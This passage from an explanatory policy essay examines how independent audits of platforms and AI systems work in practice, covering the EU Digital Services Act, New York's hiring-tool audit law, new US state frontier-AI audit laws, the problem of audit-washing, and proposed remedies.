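Yet most individual conclusions were favourable. KPMG (2026) calculated that the share of positive conclusions rose from 72 to 79 per cent between the two rounds, while negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform can fail overall even when most of its conclusions are positive. If an audit covered 40 duties, and each had an independent 6 per cent chance of a negative conclusion, 92 per cent of platforms would fail overall. An overall opinion is therefore a poor measure of how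 serious a platform's failings are.

The improvement is also hard to interpret. Platforms may have corrected faults, or auditors may have become more lenient, and the second round included four services that had never been audited under the Act. KPMG conducts such audits and has an interest in showing that they work. Its three categories (positive, positive with comments and negative) add up to 100 per cent in both years, so the figures seem to leave out the duties on which auditors gave no opinion.

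Auditors tended to withhold opinions where regulators were most concerned. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed the 19 first-round reports on the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health. Three large firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) produced 17 of them. The auditors mostly checked procedures, such as whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. The Act also requires a new assessment before a platform launches a feature that could have a critical effect on these risks. At least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when a new assessment is needed, but none of the three said that a particular launch should have triggered an assessment.

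The three firms belong to an industry group that advises auditors that, in many cases, they should give no conclusion on a duty the Commission is already investigating. The group reasons that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no opinion on systemic risks for this reason. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The group's concern is understandable, but an auditor could state what evidence it saw and base a conclusion on that.

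### X replaces its auditor

FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X in the first round, was the only auditor to find a breach of the systemic-risk duties. It concluded that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. In one case, X said it had made a separate assessment but could not produce it for the auditor.

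X declined to follow the recommendations, citing the Commission's unfinished investigation. The Act lets a platform explain why it will not implement such recommendations, although *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal study of online advertising, describes them as mandatory. X then hired a different firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO belongs to the same industry group as the three large firms and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

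Albert asks whether this is "audit capture", where auditors serve the interests of the companies they audit. X's motive is uncertain, since the Act does not require platforms to keep the same auditor and other EU audit rules require periodic changes. The effect is clearer, because the second report gives no verdict on duties that the first report found X to be breaching.

### Enforcement over data access

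The DSA lets researchers as well as hired auditors examine platforms. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks, and platforms must also let qualified researchers use data that are already public.

The Commission has enforced this second duty. On 5 December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros for breaching the Act's transparency rules. X had failed to give researchers access to public data, and the other breaches concerned its verification badge and its advertisement archive. In October 2025 the Commission had also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data.

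The fine is a much firmer consequence than any that followed from X's audit, and it did not depend on the audit. The Commission opened its investigation in 2023, before any DSA audit report existed.

### The new state laws on frontier AI

American states have started to write audit rules for the developers of frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. In these reports, developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to use any. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while public bodies verify what the companies say about them. They think California still needs to strengthen the organisations that could do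 this verification.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires a yearly independent audit and sets rules for access to the results, how long to keep them and what to publish, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on several of these laws. Like SB 53, it lets each developer write its own safety framework, so a company that promises little will find it easier to pass its audit.

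Three other laws of 2026 concern the auditors themselves:

- California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations.
- California's AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and forbids anyone who is not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit.
- Virginia's HB 797 tells a legislative commission to study a licensing system and recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

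None of the three has yet produced a standard that an auditor could use. If the Californian register defines an audit very broadly, it could deter academics from running studies like *Gender Shades*, which tested products without the companies' consent.

Federal requirements are still only proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would make developers of the most advanced models submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes a growing number of other plans from legislators, the executive and industry. These plans, which span all levels of government, include audits of particular uses, certification by private bodies, a single national tester and evaluators who work inside AI companies. Any bill that Congress has not passed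 when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The main federal framework for managing AI risks, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, remains voluntary.

### The charge of audit-washing

Critics worry that weak audits do harm. The German Marshall Fund calls it "audit-washing" when a company takes credit for an audit too poor to reveal the company's problems, or uses one to excuse them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

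There is some evidence of this in New York. The law never required companies to prove that their hiring software was free of bias, although early news reports said it did. Gerchick and colleagues found a software vendor that said its audit ensured that no bias influenced its screening, although the public version of the audit did not include the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

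Vague standards make such claims easier, and so does the way auditors are paid. Under both Local Law 144 and the DSA, the company chooses and pays its auditor. Auditors can still write critical reports, as FTI did about X and the civil rights auditors did about Facebook. But an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has an incentive to be lenient, given what happened to FTI. Not all of the new state rules remove this incentive. California's register will determine who may conduct audits, but a developer could still choose the most lenient auditor on it.

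Even a well-conducted audit can also fail to bring about change. When Facebook's civil rights audit appeared without firm commitments from the company, the campaigner Rashad Robinson called it "a road map without a vehicle". An employer in New York may publish a ratio of 0.5 and change nothing, and a platform in Europe may reject its auditor's advice if it gives reasons. The charge of audit-washing is therefore justified for much of current practice. But that does not make audits useless, since critics learned of many of these failings from audits or from reviews of them.

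### Which remedies have been tried?

| Remedy | Where tried | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| Register or license auditors | Enacted in California, under study in Virginia | None yet |
| Set the calculation in advance | Local Law 144 | Auditors still calculated the same ratio in different ways |
| Set general rules on evidence | DSA | Auditors tested the same duty with very different rigour |
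| Guarantee access to data and premises | DSA | TikTok's auditor still lacked evidence on some points |
| Limit conflicts of interest | DSA | X could still replace a critical auditor |
| Have a public body review the audits | New York City | The department overlooked most of the problems that the Comptroller identified |
| Collect all audits in one public archive | Proposed for future laws | Not tried in New York City |

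Set standards are necessary, but Local Law 144 shows how detailed they need to be. Under the law's definition, no impact ratio can exceed 1, yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54 per cent of the audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when finding the highest rate. A better standard would settle that question, limit how much demographic data may be missing, and require auditors to calculate the ratio at the employer's actual cut-off score.

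A city archive of audits would be among the cheapest remedies. Employers in New York often replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 had a counterpart for 2024. If employers had to file every audit with the city, officials could see which ones had stopped publishing them, and researchers would not need hundreds of hours to find the documents.

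Nobody has seriously tried to make auditors financially independent of the companies they audit. Solarova and colleagues mention compulsory rotation of audit firms, publicly funded auditors and adversarial audits as options that lawmakers have overlooked. A regulator could also assign an auditor to each platform and charge the platform a fee. Under that arrangement, X could not have replaced FTI, but the regulator would need enough expertise to choose auditors well.

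### Are mandatory audits premature?

One can reasonably argue that legislators should wait. Singer and colleagues point out that acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, though delay may leave the public exposed. Krywko reports that there is still no agreed standard for a rigorous audit of frontier models. Maurice Chiodo told him that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, and such people are scarce. If a law requires hundreds of audits before there are enough competent auditors, companies will buy audits from whoever offers them, competent or not.

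The argument for waiting is weaker for simpler systems. Methods for auditing a loan-scoring model or a hiring tool have existed for years, and New York's audits suffered mainly from missing data, loose rules and poor enforcement, which waiting would not have fixed. The early DSA reports, though flawed, showed regulators which terms need a definition, and they could hardly have learned this without any audits.

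A law can require records before it requires audits, because a regulator can improve a standard later but nobody can recreate a missing log. By this reasoning, the AI Act is right to make developers document their systems while methods of examining them are still developing. The Digital Omnibus's postponement of these documentation duties is harder to justify, although it gave companies time to prepare.

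Cost is a separate objection. A developer with billions in revenue can afford the $300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues estimated for a basic frontier audit, but a start-up with ten employees may not be able to. Most of the laws make allowances for smaller companies. The DSA's audits and SB 53's main duties apply only to very large companies, and the AI Act lets small companies use a simplified form of technical documentation. Local Law 144 has no size threshold, so even a small firm that relies on a score needs an audit.

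Small firms also have too little data. Detecting a gap between selection rates of 50 and 40 per cent takes 385 applicants per group, so an employer with 100 applicants a year from each group would need almost four years of data. Pooling data across employers solves that problem and spreads the cost, but it can hide an employer that uses the software badly. Legislators could require the software's vendor to pay for one thorough audit and require each small employer to report only its own applicant numbers, selection rates and cut-off score. An employer that keeps a proper log could produce those figures in an afternoon.
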